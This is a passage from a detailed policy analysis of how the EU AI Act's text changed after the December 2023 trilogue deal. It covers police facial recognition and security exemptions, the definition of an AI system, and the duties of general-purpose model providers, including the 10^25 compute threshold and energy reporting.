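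The negotiators worked in English, and none of these lists changed the English text, which is a good reason to regard them as corrections of translation errors. A government that wanted to change the deal through a corrigendum would have had to change the English version too, as the GDPR's 2018 corrigendum did for the powers of the European Data Protection Board. Any late change to the substance of the AI Act was much more likely made between 8 December 2023 and 21 January 2024.

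## Police facial recognition and security exemptions in the AI Act

Critics of the AI Act's late drafting mostly point to the clause on how police may search recorded footage for a face. *Post-remote biometric identification*, also called retrospective facial recognition, means identifying people after the event, usually by comparing a face from a recording with a database of photographs. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, counts 16 member states whose police did this before the Act. Austria's police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. Hungary held 30 million photographs for such searches and Italy 17 million.

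### From "a serious crime" to "a criminal offence"

Parliament's June 2023 mandate banned retrospective identification except for serious crimes with a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*. The governments did not want a ban. On 24 November the Spanish presidency proposed to the ambassadors classifying the practice as high-risk instead, according to a note from the Council of the European Union.

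During the last trilogue in December, the Council presented a text that the German news site netzpolitik.org later published in full. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning compares it with Parliament's demands. The Council offered to classify retrospective identification as high-risk and to make users notify two supervisory authorities, but it did not offer to limit the types of crime covered or to give a judge a role.

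The European Parliament announced a much stricter result on 9 December. In its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it said police would use the technology "strictly in the targeted search" of people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The compromise text that the Council of the European Union sent to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024 had no such limit, and neither does the published law.

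| | Parliament's press release, 9 December 2023 | Compromise text, January 2024, Article 29(6a) | Published law, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted searches | Targeted searches for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime | Searches linked to any criminal offence, criminal proceeding or threat of an offence, or to a specific missing person | The same |
| Who approves | A judge | A judge, or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review | The same |
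| When | In advance | In advance or within 48 hours | The same |
| Exception from approval | None mentioned | First identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence | The same |

Suppose a camera in a railway station records a man spraying graffiti on a wall. Nobody recognises him, and the police want to compare his face with their photographs of people they have arrested.

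Under the rule in the press release, police could not use facial recognition to find a graffiti suspect. Graffiti is a crime in much of the EU, but few people would call it a serious one. In Germany, damaging property carries at most two years in prison. The Act reserves live facial recognition of suspects for a list of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Under the January text the police may run the search, because spraying the wall is a criminal offence. They need no approval, because the man is unknown, which makes this a first identification, and the recording provides verifiable facts that link him to the offence. According to a paper critical of the Act and printed by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the same is true under the published article, and the police do not need approval even afterwards.

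The search returns a name. The police want to look for the same man in a month of recordings from other stations, to see whether he has sprayed elsewhere. This is a targeted search for a suspect, so they must request approval, but they may start first and send the request within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not use the match alone as the basis for a decision that harms him legally. They must record each use in the police file and report their uses every year to the supervisory authorities.

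The approval rule therefore does not cover the first search, when the police know least. That search compares an unknown face with everyone in the database, and an innocent person with a similar face is most likely to come under suspicion at this stage.

Police may start a live facial recognition search without approval only in a justified emergency, and must then request approval within 24 hours. They may start searching recorded footage without approval even when there is no emergency.

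The published article gives the same result in the graffiti case. The lawyer-linguists replaced "prior" with "ex ante" and "in any case" with "in no case", and moved the paragraph from Article 29 to Article 26. The paragraph's duties do not bind the police yet because they belong to the high-risk rules, which now apply from December 2027. Parliament voted to delay those rules in March 2026, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* reported.

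The article forbids searches carried out "in an untargeted way, without any link" to a crime, a threat or a missing person, but the meaning of this wording remains unclear. If the words after the comma explain what "untargeted" means, every search needs such a link. If they add a further condition, the ban might not cover a targeted search for somebody who has committed no crime. According to an article in the retailer Galaxus's online magazine, the German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn thought police could use the technology even against minor administrative offences. That is right only on the second reading, which seems less natural.

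Hahn's other objection, that police might have to wait only a few minutes before a search counts as retrospective, is harder to answer. The Act defines live identification as taking place without "significant delay". Tracol notes that the law does not define such a delay and that it needs a case-by-case assessment. A search for the graffiti sprayer the next morning would fall outside the rules on live recognition, but it is uncertain whether a search while he was still on the platform would.

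### Who removed the limit

Hahn had direct knowledge of the deal because she followed the negotiations as a shadow rapporteur for the liberal Renew group. On 12 January 2024 Table.Media reported that she found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had produced a final text that departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, which relays a Politico report, the change was already in the full legal text of 22 December. If this is right, the limit disappeared within two weeks of the deal, before Belgium took over the presidency and before the January work on the recitals.

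The Reclaim Your Face coalition, which campaigns against biometric surveillance, gives a similar account. It says that Spanish representatives had promised nothing substantive would change after 8 December, but that governments then pressed Parliament's negotiators until they reluctantly agreed to delete the limit and weaken other safeguards.

In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Patrick Breyer, a German MEP for the Pirate Party, complained that the law permits facial recognition for petty offences and so falls short of what Parliament's press release promised. He feared that cities could use it to drive out homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute graffiti sprayers.

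The Council did not acknowledge any change. In its January note, the presidency presented the articles as settled in the trilogue and did not mention serious crimes. It described the new rule as "additional safeguards" on top of the high-risk classification, which is accurate when measured against the Council's mandate. The governments had entered the trilogue offering only a duty to notify, and came out with an approval procedure, a ban on untargeted searches and annual reports.

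There are three possible explanations for the gap between the press release and the text. One is that the negotiators agreed on the limit and somebody took it out. The wording partly supports this. Both the press release and the January article describe a targeted search for a person "convicted or suspected of having committed" either "a serious crime" (the release) or "a criminal offence" (the article). The overlap suggests that the press officers were working from a draft or a note. However, the release uses the phrase to describe the only permitted search, while the article uses it to describe the search that needs approval.

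Another explanation is that Parliament's press release overstated what its negotiators had won. The Galaxus article points out that the Council did not mention the limit when it announced the deal. Parliament's release also left out other details, such as the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition that were already in the Council's trilogue text. But an exaggerated release would not explain why Hahn, who knew the negotiations, also remembered a stricter deal.

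The remaining possibility is that nobody had written a precise rule by the end of the trilogue. Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote a few days after the deal that it included no definitive legal text and that the technical meetings would therefore be very important. Henning thought at the time that it "remains to be seen" what the limit to serious crimes would mean.

The critics' descriptions support this explanation because they disagree about what was lost. Parliament's release and Breyer refer to serious crimes. Reclaim Your Face refers to "serious cross-border crimes", a narrower category that would exclude a murder committed and investigated in one town. The Galaxus article reports that the presidency had deleted a list of offences. If there had been an agreed clause, somebody would probably have quoted it. They may still all have meant the same thing, since EU laws often define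 serious crime with a list drawn from cross-border cooperation, and Parliament's release mentioned "strictly defined lists of crime" one sentence before it referred to serious crimes.

The most likely explanation combines two of these. The politicians agreed to limit retrospective searches to serious crimes without defining those crimes. When staff drafted the rule over the next two weeks, the Council's side wanted the limit left out, and Parliament's negotiators accepted this. No finished clause was altered, but removing the limit changed the substance of what Parliament had announced. Only the last working text of the trilogue could confirm this account.

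On the day of the vote in March 2024, the European Parliament wrote in a second release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that retrospective use required "judicial authorisation being linked to a criminal offence". Parliament had dropped the word "serious" from its earlier description, but it still described a stricter rule than the article, which also accepts approval by an administrative authority and requires no approval for a first identification.

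Replacing a list or definition of serious crimes with "criminal offence" also makes the limit differ between countries. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave the example of abortion in Poland. Polish law punishes people who help a woman to have an illegal abortion, so the police there could search camera footage for a helper. A common EU list would have ruled this out unless it included that offence.

It is less certain who asked for the change. Reclaim Your Face names France as the country "reportedly" leading the effort, and connects this with the Paris Olympics in summer 2024. France had an interest, as its police have been able to compare faces with a national criminal records database since 2012, according to Tracol, and the database held about 8 million photographs. But the internal documents journalists have published on France's lobbying date from before the last trilogue, so they do not show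 who drafted this clause afterwards.

Hahn protested three weeks before the ambassadors approved the text and two months before Parliament voted. The protest did not bring the limit back, probably because the MEPs who objected lacked a majority. Henning, citing Euractiv, reports that Dragoș Tudorache, co-rapporteur and a member of Hahn's group, had apparently supported the Council's demands in the trilogue for a time. Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Socialist group, whose party governed Spain, had apparently done the same. Parliament adopted the law by 523 votes to 46.

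### The national security exemption

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. This exemption had been in dispute for more than a year. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 internal Council documents for the journalists' network Investigate Europe in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. They found that on 18 November 2022 France's representative told the ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence had to remain "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

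The governments wrote the exclusion into their general approach in December 2022, but Parliament would not accept the wording. In its note of 24 November 2023, the Spanish presidency therefore proposed splitting the exclusion in two. One part would protect member states' powers over national security. The other would exempt AI systems from the Act entirely, but only those for military or defence purposes.

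The Council's trilogue text has this structure. Agence Europe described the deal in the same terms, as allowing AI systems for military or defence purposes, including when an external contractor uses them. The January text also lists "national security", alongside "military" and "defence", in the part that excludes whole systems. The presidency had described this addition to the ambassadors as fine-tuning.

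The addition matters most for companies, such as a firm that sells face-search software only to a domestic intelligence service. The trilogue wording protected the state's powers, but the software served neither military nor defence purposes, so a court might have held the firm to a provider's duties on testing and documentation. Under the January wording, the Act does not apply to the software.

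The governments thus recovered part of what the presidency had been ready to give up in November. The term "national security" may have returned on the last day of the trilogue or in the weeks that followed. An anonymous source in Parliament told Investigate Europe that the battle over this exemption was "one of the toughest and we lost it", which suggests open negotiation during the trilogue. Agence Europe's description of the deal suggests that the term returned later.

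Maggiore and colleagues overstate the exemption when they conclude that states could now freely monitor climate demonstrations if the police have national security concerns. The exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes, and according to a recital in the published law, a system comes back under the Act if somebody also uses it for law enforcement. A police force that uses software to search footage for graffiti sprayers could therefore not exempt the same software because of a demonstration. It could buy a second system, though, and the Act does not name anyone who would check whether the purpose is really national security.

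Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the AI Act's national security exemption conflicts with 2020 and 2022 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that private companies remain subject to EU law when they keep customers' data for national security purposes, and that states must justify national security exceptions. The rulings concerned privacy law, so they do not by themselves bring a company under the AI Act. But they mean that a company helping an intelligence service is still bound by data protection law.

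### Predictive policing, emotions and biometric categories

Parliament had also wanted to ban several other police uses of AI. The Council's note of 24 November, its trilogue text and the January compromise together show when the governments obtained each exemption.

| Practice | Council's position, 24 November 2023 | Council's text in the last trilogue | January 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | A limited ban on predictions about individuals | No criminal investigation of a person solely because of a prediction | No assessment of a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits |
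| Emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education only | The same, except for medical or safety reasons | The same |
| Biometric categorisation | A very limited ban | Ban, unless the characteristic has a direct link with a specific crime or threat | Ban, except for labelling lawfully acquired data and categorising biometric data in law enforcement |

The timing is clearest for the exemption that lets police use emotion recognition. Parliament's mandate would have banned the technology in workplaces, education, law enforcement and border control. Maggiore and colleagues report that on 29 November 2023 Denmark's ambassador said any ban had to be proportionate, and that the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line. The ambassadors were prepared to accept a ban only for workplaces and education, and the deal announced on 9 December covered only those two settings. The Council's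 trilogue text also contained the exemption for medical and safety reasons, in almost the same words as the January version, so the technical meetings did not introduce it, even though some critics first saw it in January.

Later drafting strengthened the ban on predictive policing. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador had defended the technology as an important tool, and a month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland had argued against a complete ban. The Council's trilogue text would only have stopped police from opening an investigation on the basis of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. The January text forbids the risk assessment itself and bars companies from selling systems for that purpose. This was a gain for Parliament, but the ban does not cover predictions about places, and police can avoid it by basing their assessment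 on something in addition to a person's profile.

France had also lobbied on biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by bodily data. On 24 November 2023 it asked to keep the option of searching for people by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The Council put such an exemption into its trilogue text. In its release of 9 December, Parliament announced a ban with no police exemption, and Henning concluded from the first reports that the MEPs had won this point.

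The January text contains an exemption after all, but it no longer requires a link to a specific crime or threat. The new clause permits "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The change was made during the trilogue or later, possibly in the same two weeks of drafting as the rule on footage. Reclaim Your Face fears that police will now be able to sort people in camera recordings by skin colour. A recital in the published law suggests a narrower meaning, since its examples are sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the article itself does not contain that restriction.

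### Live facial recognition and other police exceptions

Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition in the trilogue, according to its own press release. Police may use it to search for certain victims, to prevent serious threats to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects of listed crimes. Maggiore and colleagues report that France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked in late November for a longer list but did not get one. The Council's trilogue text had 19 entries, and the final law has 16, omitting computer crime, arson and the trafficking of cultural goods. Greece demanded an exclusion for prisons and border zones, which the published law includes in a recital.

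Some safeguards became stricter and others weaker between the Council's trilogue text and the January text. The deadline for requesting approval in an emergency fell from 48 to 24 hours, and police could no longer postpone the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. But the Council's text required a judge's approval, while the January text also accepted approval from an independent administrative authority. Parliament announced "prior judicial authorisation" in December and "judicial or administrative authorisation" in March. The January text also removed the Commission's power to oversee member states' use of the technology and only required it to publish annual reports.

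Breyer warned that police could justify permanent live surveillance of any public space, because more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes. But the approval must limit each use to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought, and a permanent search for thousands of people would hardly meet that requirement.

Most of the other police exceptions were in the Council's revised mandate before the last trilogue began. For example, police and border authorities register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and in urgent cases the police may use a system before it has passed its conformity assessment. In return, the governments openly made two concessions. They restored the Commission's control over emergency approvals, which they had deleted in 2022, and accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies under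 equivalent conditions, would supervise police use of AI. Agence Europe headlined its report on that day's talks "Victory for the EU Council on security issues".

### What national law still forbids

These exemptions give the police no new powers. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that it is "not correct" to infer from an exception in the Act that a practice is lawful, since national constitutions also protect people's rights. The Act leaves in place the EU's directive on police data, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and, in most cases, where a law authorises it. The Act itself bars police from using live facial recognition unless a national law allows it.

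Governments may also set stricter rules than the Act on both live and retrospective identification. The Commission reminded them of this in the statement it issued with the Coreper vote, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. A country could therefore restore the serious-crimes limit for its own police.

Germany is an example of how much depends on national law. Its government wants police to be able to compare faces with pictures on the internet, and has had to propose separate legal powers for this. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and campaign group, lists draft provisions for the federal criminal police, the federal police, criminal investigations and the asylum office. According to an expert submission to the Bundestag, such matching interferes considerably with fundamental rights and must comply with those rights, the police data directive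 and the AI Act. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, examines whether such matching is compatible with the Act. The question arises because the Act bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and a search of all public images may need such a database.

The European Court of Human Rights adds another limit. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it held that the Moscow police had violated a protester's rights. According to Simmler and Canova's summary of the judgment, the police had identified him by using facial recognition on camera footage and social media images. Searching for the graffiti sprayer would be easier to defend than searching for a peaceful protester, but in both cases a court would ask whether the interference with the person's rights was necessary.

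Tracol doubts that such rulings change much in practice, because police in Moscow and South Wales kept using facial recognition after losing in court. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Russia had left the human rights convention before the judgment, and the British court had objected to unclear rules on where police could use the technology and whom they could look for, not to the technology itself.

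Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes the stronger objection that oversight mostly begins after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Tracol's own examples fit this, because in both cases the law limited the police only after they had broken it. Sweden's data protection authority found in 2021 that the police had used a facial recognition app unlawfully, and in the same year the Dutch police deleted 218,000 photographs that should never have been in their database.

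## Definitions and duties for general-purpose AI models

The rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, kept nearly all of their announced limits after the deal, although France pressed for changes until shortly before the ambassadors voted. The rules on police searches, by contrast, lost one of theirs within weeks. A draft of the general-purpose model rules survives from the first day of the last trilogue, so most of the later changes to them can be dated fairly closely.

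### What counts as an AI system

Most of the Act applies to a company only if its product is an "AI system", so the definition of that term determines how far the law reaches. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software built with techniques listed in an annex. Parliament dropped the list and defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with varying autonomy. The Council still referred to machine learning and to approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, and it required the system to "infer" how to reach its objectives.

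The fourth column of the table in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 24 November, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. In pursuit of stated or implicit goals, it "infers" from its input how to produce results such as forecasts, text, advice or choices. This closely follows the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had revised its own wording that month. Staff had marked the row green, and the published Article 3(1) differs from it only in a few linking words. Officials had finished the definition two weeks before the deal, and it matched neither institution's mandate.

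A recital, rather than the article itself, explains what "infer" means. It is number 6 in the compromise text of January 2024 and number 12 in the published law. It excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", but it counts as AI the approaches that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an early expert system for medical diagnosis ran on rules that doctors had supplied. The presidency told the ambassadors in its covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), that the recital "clarifies" the definition and that the Commission would write guidelines.

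The European Commission first published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They include expert systems in the definition but exclude databases that sort customers, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, forecasts that always predict the past average, and chess programs that evaluate positions by fixed rules. Yet they also list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, and these chess programs work by searching.

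The exclusion with the largest consequences concerns linear and logistic regression, statistical methods that learn from past cases how much weight to give each factor. The Commission concedes that such models can infer, but considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and treats their long-established use as a sign of this. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that banks had asked for the exclusion. Its wording is badly drafted. Read strictly, it covers software that speeds up or approximates regression, and leaves open whether a score calculated by regression is also excluded.

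Suppose a lender decides on loans with one of three systems.

| How the lender scores applicants | Article 3(1) alone | With the recital | With the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of points that staff wrote, such as ten points for a permanent job | Arguable | Not AI | Not AI |
| Logistic regression trained on past loans | AI | AI, because it learns from data | Probably not AI |
| A neural network trained on the same loans | AI | AI | AI |

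Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The Spanish presidency wanted to end the exemption for small lenders, but the guidelines may now exempt lenders of any size that use an older method, so two people whom a bank rejects for the same reason could have different rights. The 2026 amendments delayed lenders' duties until December 2027, which gives a court time to disagree with the guidelines before anyone loses much.

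Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a lawyers' commentary, expected organisations to welcome the exclusion of regression, but found no obvious logic in the examples and argued that the Commission had magnified the recital's contradictions. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), reached a similar conclusion the day after the Commission published the guidelines.

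### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Council's 2022 mandate regulated general-purpose AI *systems* that companies might use for high-risk purposes, and left the details to the Commission. Parliament wrote its requirements into the law itself and applied them to "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

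In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. Several governments, including France and Germany, opposed this tiered approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 28 November the presidency circulated a compromise, printed in the Council of the European Union's second note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It would give all providers some basic duties and add more for providers of models with "systemic risk". France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency when the ambassadors were about to discuss the question on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

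Negotiators provisionally settled the rules for general-purpose AI models in the opening 22-hour session of the last trilogue. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the result was close to a Commission proposal that fell between the tiered rules and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted instead.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) was the draft under negotiation on 6 December. It is a much better baseline than Parliament's press release, but the trilogue went on for two more days, so differences between this draft and the January text may come from the politicians rather than from the staff who worked on the text afterwards.

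The text had already changed substantially in the eight days before the deal, between the presidency's paper of 28 November and the draft. The paper required every provider to evaluate its model, whereas the draft required this only for models with systemic risk. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and reporting on energy use became separate duties. The compute threshold fell by a factor of ten.

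### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Training a model takes a very large number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. Training a model on them for 35 days takes about 3 x 10^25 operations.

The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The Council's mandate set the threshold at 10^26. The final figure was 10^25, which the presidency described as higher than Parliament had initially wanted. The company's model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the final figure but would not have been under the Council's.

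| Model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations | Council's text, 28 November 2023 | Published law |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the threshold | 30 per cent of 10^26 | Three times 10^25 |
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | No | Yes |
| Other routes to systemic risk | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or a decision by the AI Office | A decision by the Commission |
| Duty to notify the Commission | Only if the model has that many business users | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it |
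| Extra safety duties | Only through one of the other routes | Yes, unless the company convinces the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk |

The Council's text was stricter in some cases. Under it, a model trained with 5 x 10^24 operations would have counted automatically once it had 10,000 business users. In the draft of 6 December, that number became one of several factors for the Commission to consider when deciding on individual models.

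The notification rule also became stricter. Under the 28 November wording, the two-week notification period began when the model met the criteria. Under the later wording, it can begin earlier. According to a recital, companies plan large training runs in advance and therefore know before training ends that their model will pass the threshold.

Another recital in the January text, which has no counterpart in the draft of 6 December, matters to companies close to the threshold. It counts the computing power used for pre-training, for generating artificial training data and for fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model. For example, a developer that uses 8 x 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 x 10^24 for generating data and 10^24 for fine-tuning has a total of 1.05 x 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. The article refers to the "cumulative amount of compute used for its training", so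 without the recital the developer could have argued that producing data with another model is not training.

The recitals also changed the lower limit of the whole regime. In the draft of 6 December, a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers set during training) "can" display the generality that makes it a general-purpose model. In the January text, such models "should be considered" to display it.

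Changing one word widened the definition of systemic risk. The December draft required a significant impact on the internal market because of a model's reach "and" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The published definition, in Article 3(65), replaces that "and" with "or". Under the draft, a company could have argued that a dangerous model with few users posed no systemic risk. Under the published wording, foreseeable harm is enough. The change came after 6 December and strengthened the safety rules, and it seems to have drawn little comment.

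### France tries to reopen the deal

France wanted a higher threshold and a less public summary of training data. The dispute became public when the full text arrived in January. Mangin reported in Agence Europe (*EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*) that France and Germany wanted to return to general-purpose AI. Other governments asked about open source and the starting dates, complained of inconsistent definitions or wanted a smaller role for the planned AI Office.

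*Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, cites a Politico report in which a French official said France was seeking to reopen the trilogue talks. The Politico report also quoted an unnamed EU official who said other member states did not share the views of France, Germany and Italy.

France's copyright proposal would have changed the substance of the rule. According to a Le Monde article cited in COMMUNIA's *AI Act: transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024), France wanted a third party to centralise requests from rights holders instead of having providers publish the summary of their training data. French officials feared that companies such as Mistral, the country's leading developer, would have to reveal how they built their models.

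COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, replied that the law required only a list of ingredients, like the one Coca-Cola prints on its bottles without revealing the formula. It also thought the plan unworkable, because everyone who publishes on the internet is a rights holder. It added that researchers and the public, who have no claims to make, would have learned nothing. This last objection is the strongest, because Parliament had announced the public summary as one of the few transparency duties for every model.

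France got neither change. When it gave way, it cited passages on the threshold and on business secrecy that were already in the text before the vote. Comparing drafts narrows down when those passages were added.

| Passage | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Text of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the threshold | The Commission "is empowered" to amend it | The Commission must adapt it as technology develops |
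| Recital on the training summary | No mention of trade secrets | Providers' trade secrets deserve "due account" |
| Purpose of the summary | More transparency about training data | Also helps copyright holders to enforce their rights |
| Checks by the AI Office | No passage | The office checks that a summary exists, without assessing individual works |

The trade-secret wording was already in the text that leaked on 22 January. So France, or somebody who shared its concerns, got it added between 6 December and that date, most likely in the last hours of the trilogue or in the technical meetings. Rights holders gained a phrase in the same recital. These changes soften or explain the duty, but providers must still publish the summary.

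The attempt failed mainly because France could not find enough allies to form a blocking minority without Germany. Parliament would also have had to accept any new wording, and its last session before the elections was in late April. Pinsent Masons expected the shortage of time to lead to a compromise with France and Germany, and the passages on updates and trade secrets could be read as such a compromise.

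Most governments had wanted looser rules on retrospective facial recognition, and the talks were closed. By contrast, France was nearly alone by the end in its position on general-purpose models, and newspapers had reported its demands. The negotiators had also written the threshold down as a number, so any change would have been obvious to all of them.

After the vote, a source told Agence Europe that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed, and that France would have to pay "close attention" to the Commission's later acts. In January 2025 France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began to apply that August, according to a document that Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) obtained for *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The threshold was still 10^25 when the duties took effect. France's request on the training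 summary was more cautious, because its culture ministry sided with rights holders and its economy ministry with AI companies.

### The announced duties in the final text

In its release of 9 December 2023, the European Parliament listed six duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Five of them are in Article 55 of the published law.

| Announced duty | Presidency's paper, 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Published law |
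|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | For all general-purpose models | Only for models with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a) |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Included | Included, now with risks from a model's development | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Test adversarially | Only a description of such tests, where applicable | A separate duty | Part of evaluation in Article 55(1)(a) |
| Report serious incidents | To the Commission | To the Commission | Article 55(1)(c), to the AI Office |
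| Protect against cyberattacks | Included | Included | Article 55(1)(d) |
| Report on energy efficiency | A possible topic for codes of practice | A duty to track, document and report energy consumption | No such duty in Article 55 |

Merging adversarial testing into evaluation did not weaken the testing requirement. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to conduct and document adversarial tests to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not specify who must do the testing. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company that relies entirely on its own staff does not clearly break the law. Incident reports now go to the AI Office instead of the Commission, but this change also matters little because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

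Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law and publish the training summary. Parliament's press release made the last two sound stricter by referring to "complying with EU copyright law" and "detailed summaries". But the presidency's paper of 28 November already had a "policy" and a "sufficiently detailed" summary, so the difference arose because the press release overstated the duties, not because late drafting changed them.

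### What happened to energy reporting

Energy reporting is the only announced safety or transparency duty for these models that shrank. The draft of 6 December required providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" known or estimated energy consumption, and an annex required all providers to include energy consumption in their technical documentation.

Only the annex entry remains, as part of Annex XI. A provider must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, or work it out from the computing power used, and must give the figure to the AI Office or a national authority only if asked. The public has no right to see it. The entry also covers smaller models, which the deleted duty did not, so the law still addresses energy use. But the entry already had that scope in the December draft, so nothing was added to make up for the deletion.

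The energy duty disappeared between 6 December and 26 January, when the presidency listed the obligations for models with systemic risk in a note and left energy out without comment. Parliament's announcement on 9 December suggests that the duty was still part of the deal when the trilogue ended, though the press officers may have worked from a slightly older list. Either way, Parliament announced a duty that the law does not contain, and its omission received far less attention than the change to the police rules.

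Parliament's word "efficiency" better describes another compromise in the draft, on the environment, that did survive. The Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and must review the bodies' progress every four years. That could eventually produce a common way to measure efficiency, but it does not oblige any company to report.

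### Open-source models

Parliament's mandate exempted free and open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models. On 28 November the presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The draft of 6 December contained such an exemption, with the text on whether these providers would still need a copyright policy in brackets.

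By January the bracket was gone and the copyright policy was compulsory. The European Union's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* exempts open-source providers from points (a) and (b), which require technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. These providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and information on its architecture and use.

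The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations has the same duties as one that keeps them secret. According to a recital in the January text, safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release, which is a reason to involve the authorities early in such cases.

Another recital, also absent from the draft of 6 December, narrows the exemption. The exemption should not cover components that a provider offers for a price or otherwise monetises, for example through paid technical support or by collecting personal data for commercial purposes. Putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as monetising it. Whether a company that gives away its model but earns money from related services qualifies for the exemption may therefore depend largely on this recital.

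The open-source exemption also covers energy reporting. Energy consumption is part of the technical documentation, so a provider of a smaller open model does not have to record it.

### Extra time and a year without fines

The January text gave providers two concessions that Parliament had not mentioned in its announcement. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began to apply got two more years to comply, and the Commission could not fine any provider of a general-purpose model during the first year.

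Neither concession is in the draft of 6 December, whose passage on dates covers only the codes of practice and the notification procedure. However, "fines" and "entry into force" were on the presidency's list of topics for the politicians in the last trilogue. The negotiators probably agreed on both concessions on 7 or 8 December and left them out of the press release. By 26 January the presidency was telling the governments that the year without fines was an "additional grace period".

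For the model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations, the release date makes a large difference.

| Release date | Duties apply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2 August 2027 | After that date |
| September 2025 | Release | 2 August 2026 |
| December 2026 | Release | Release |

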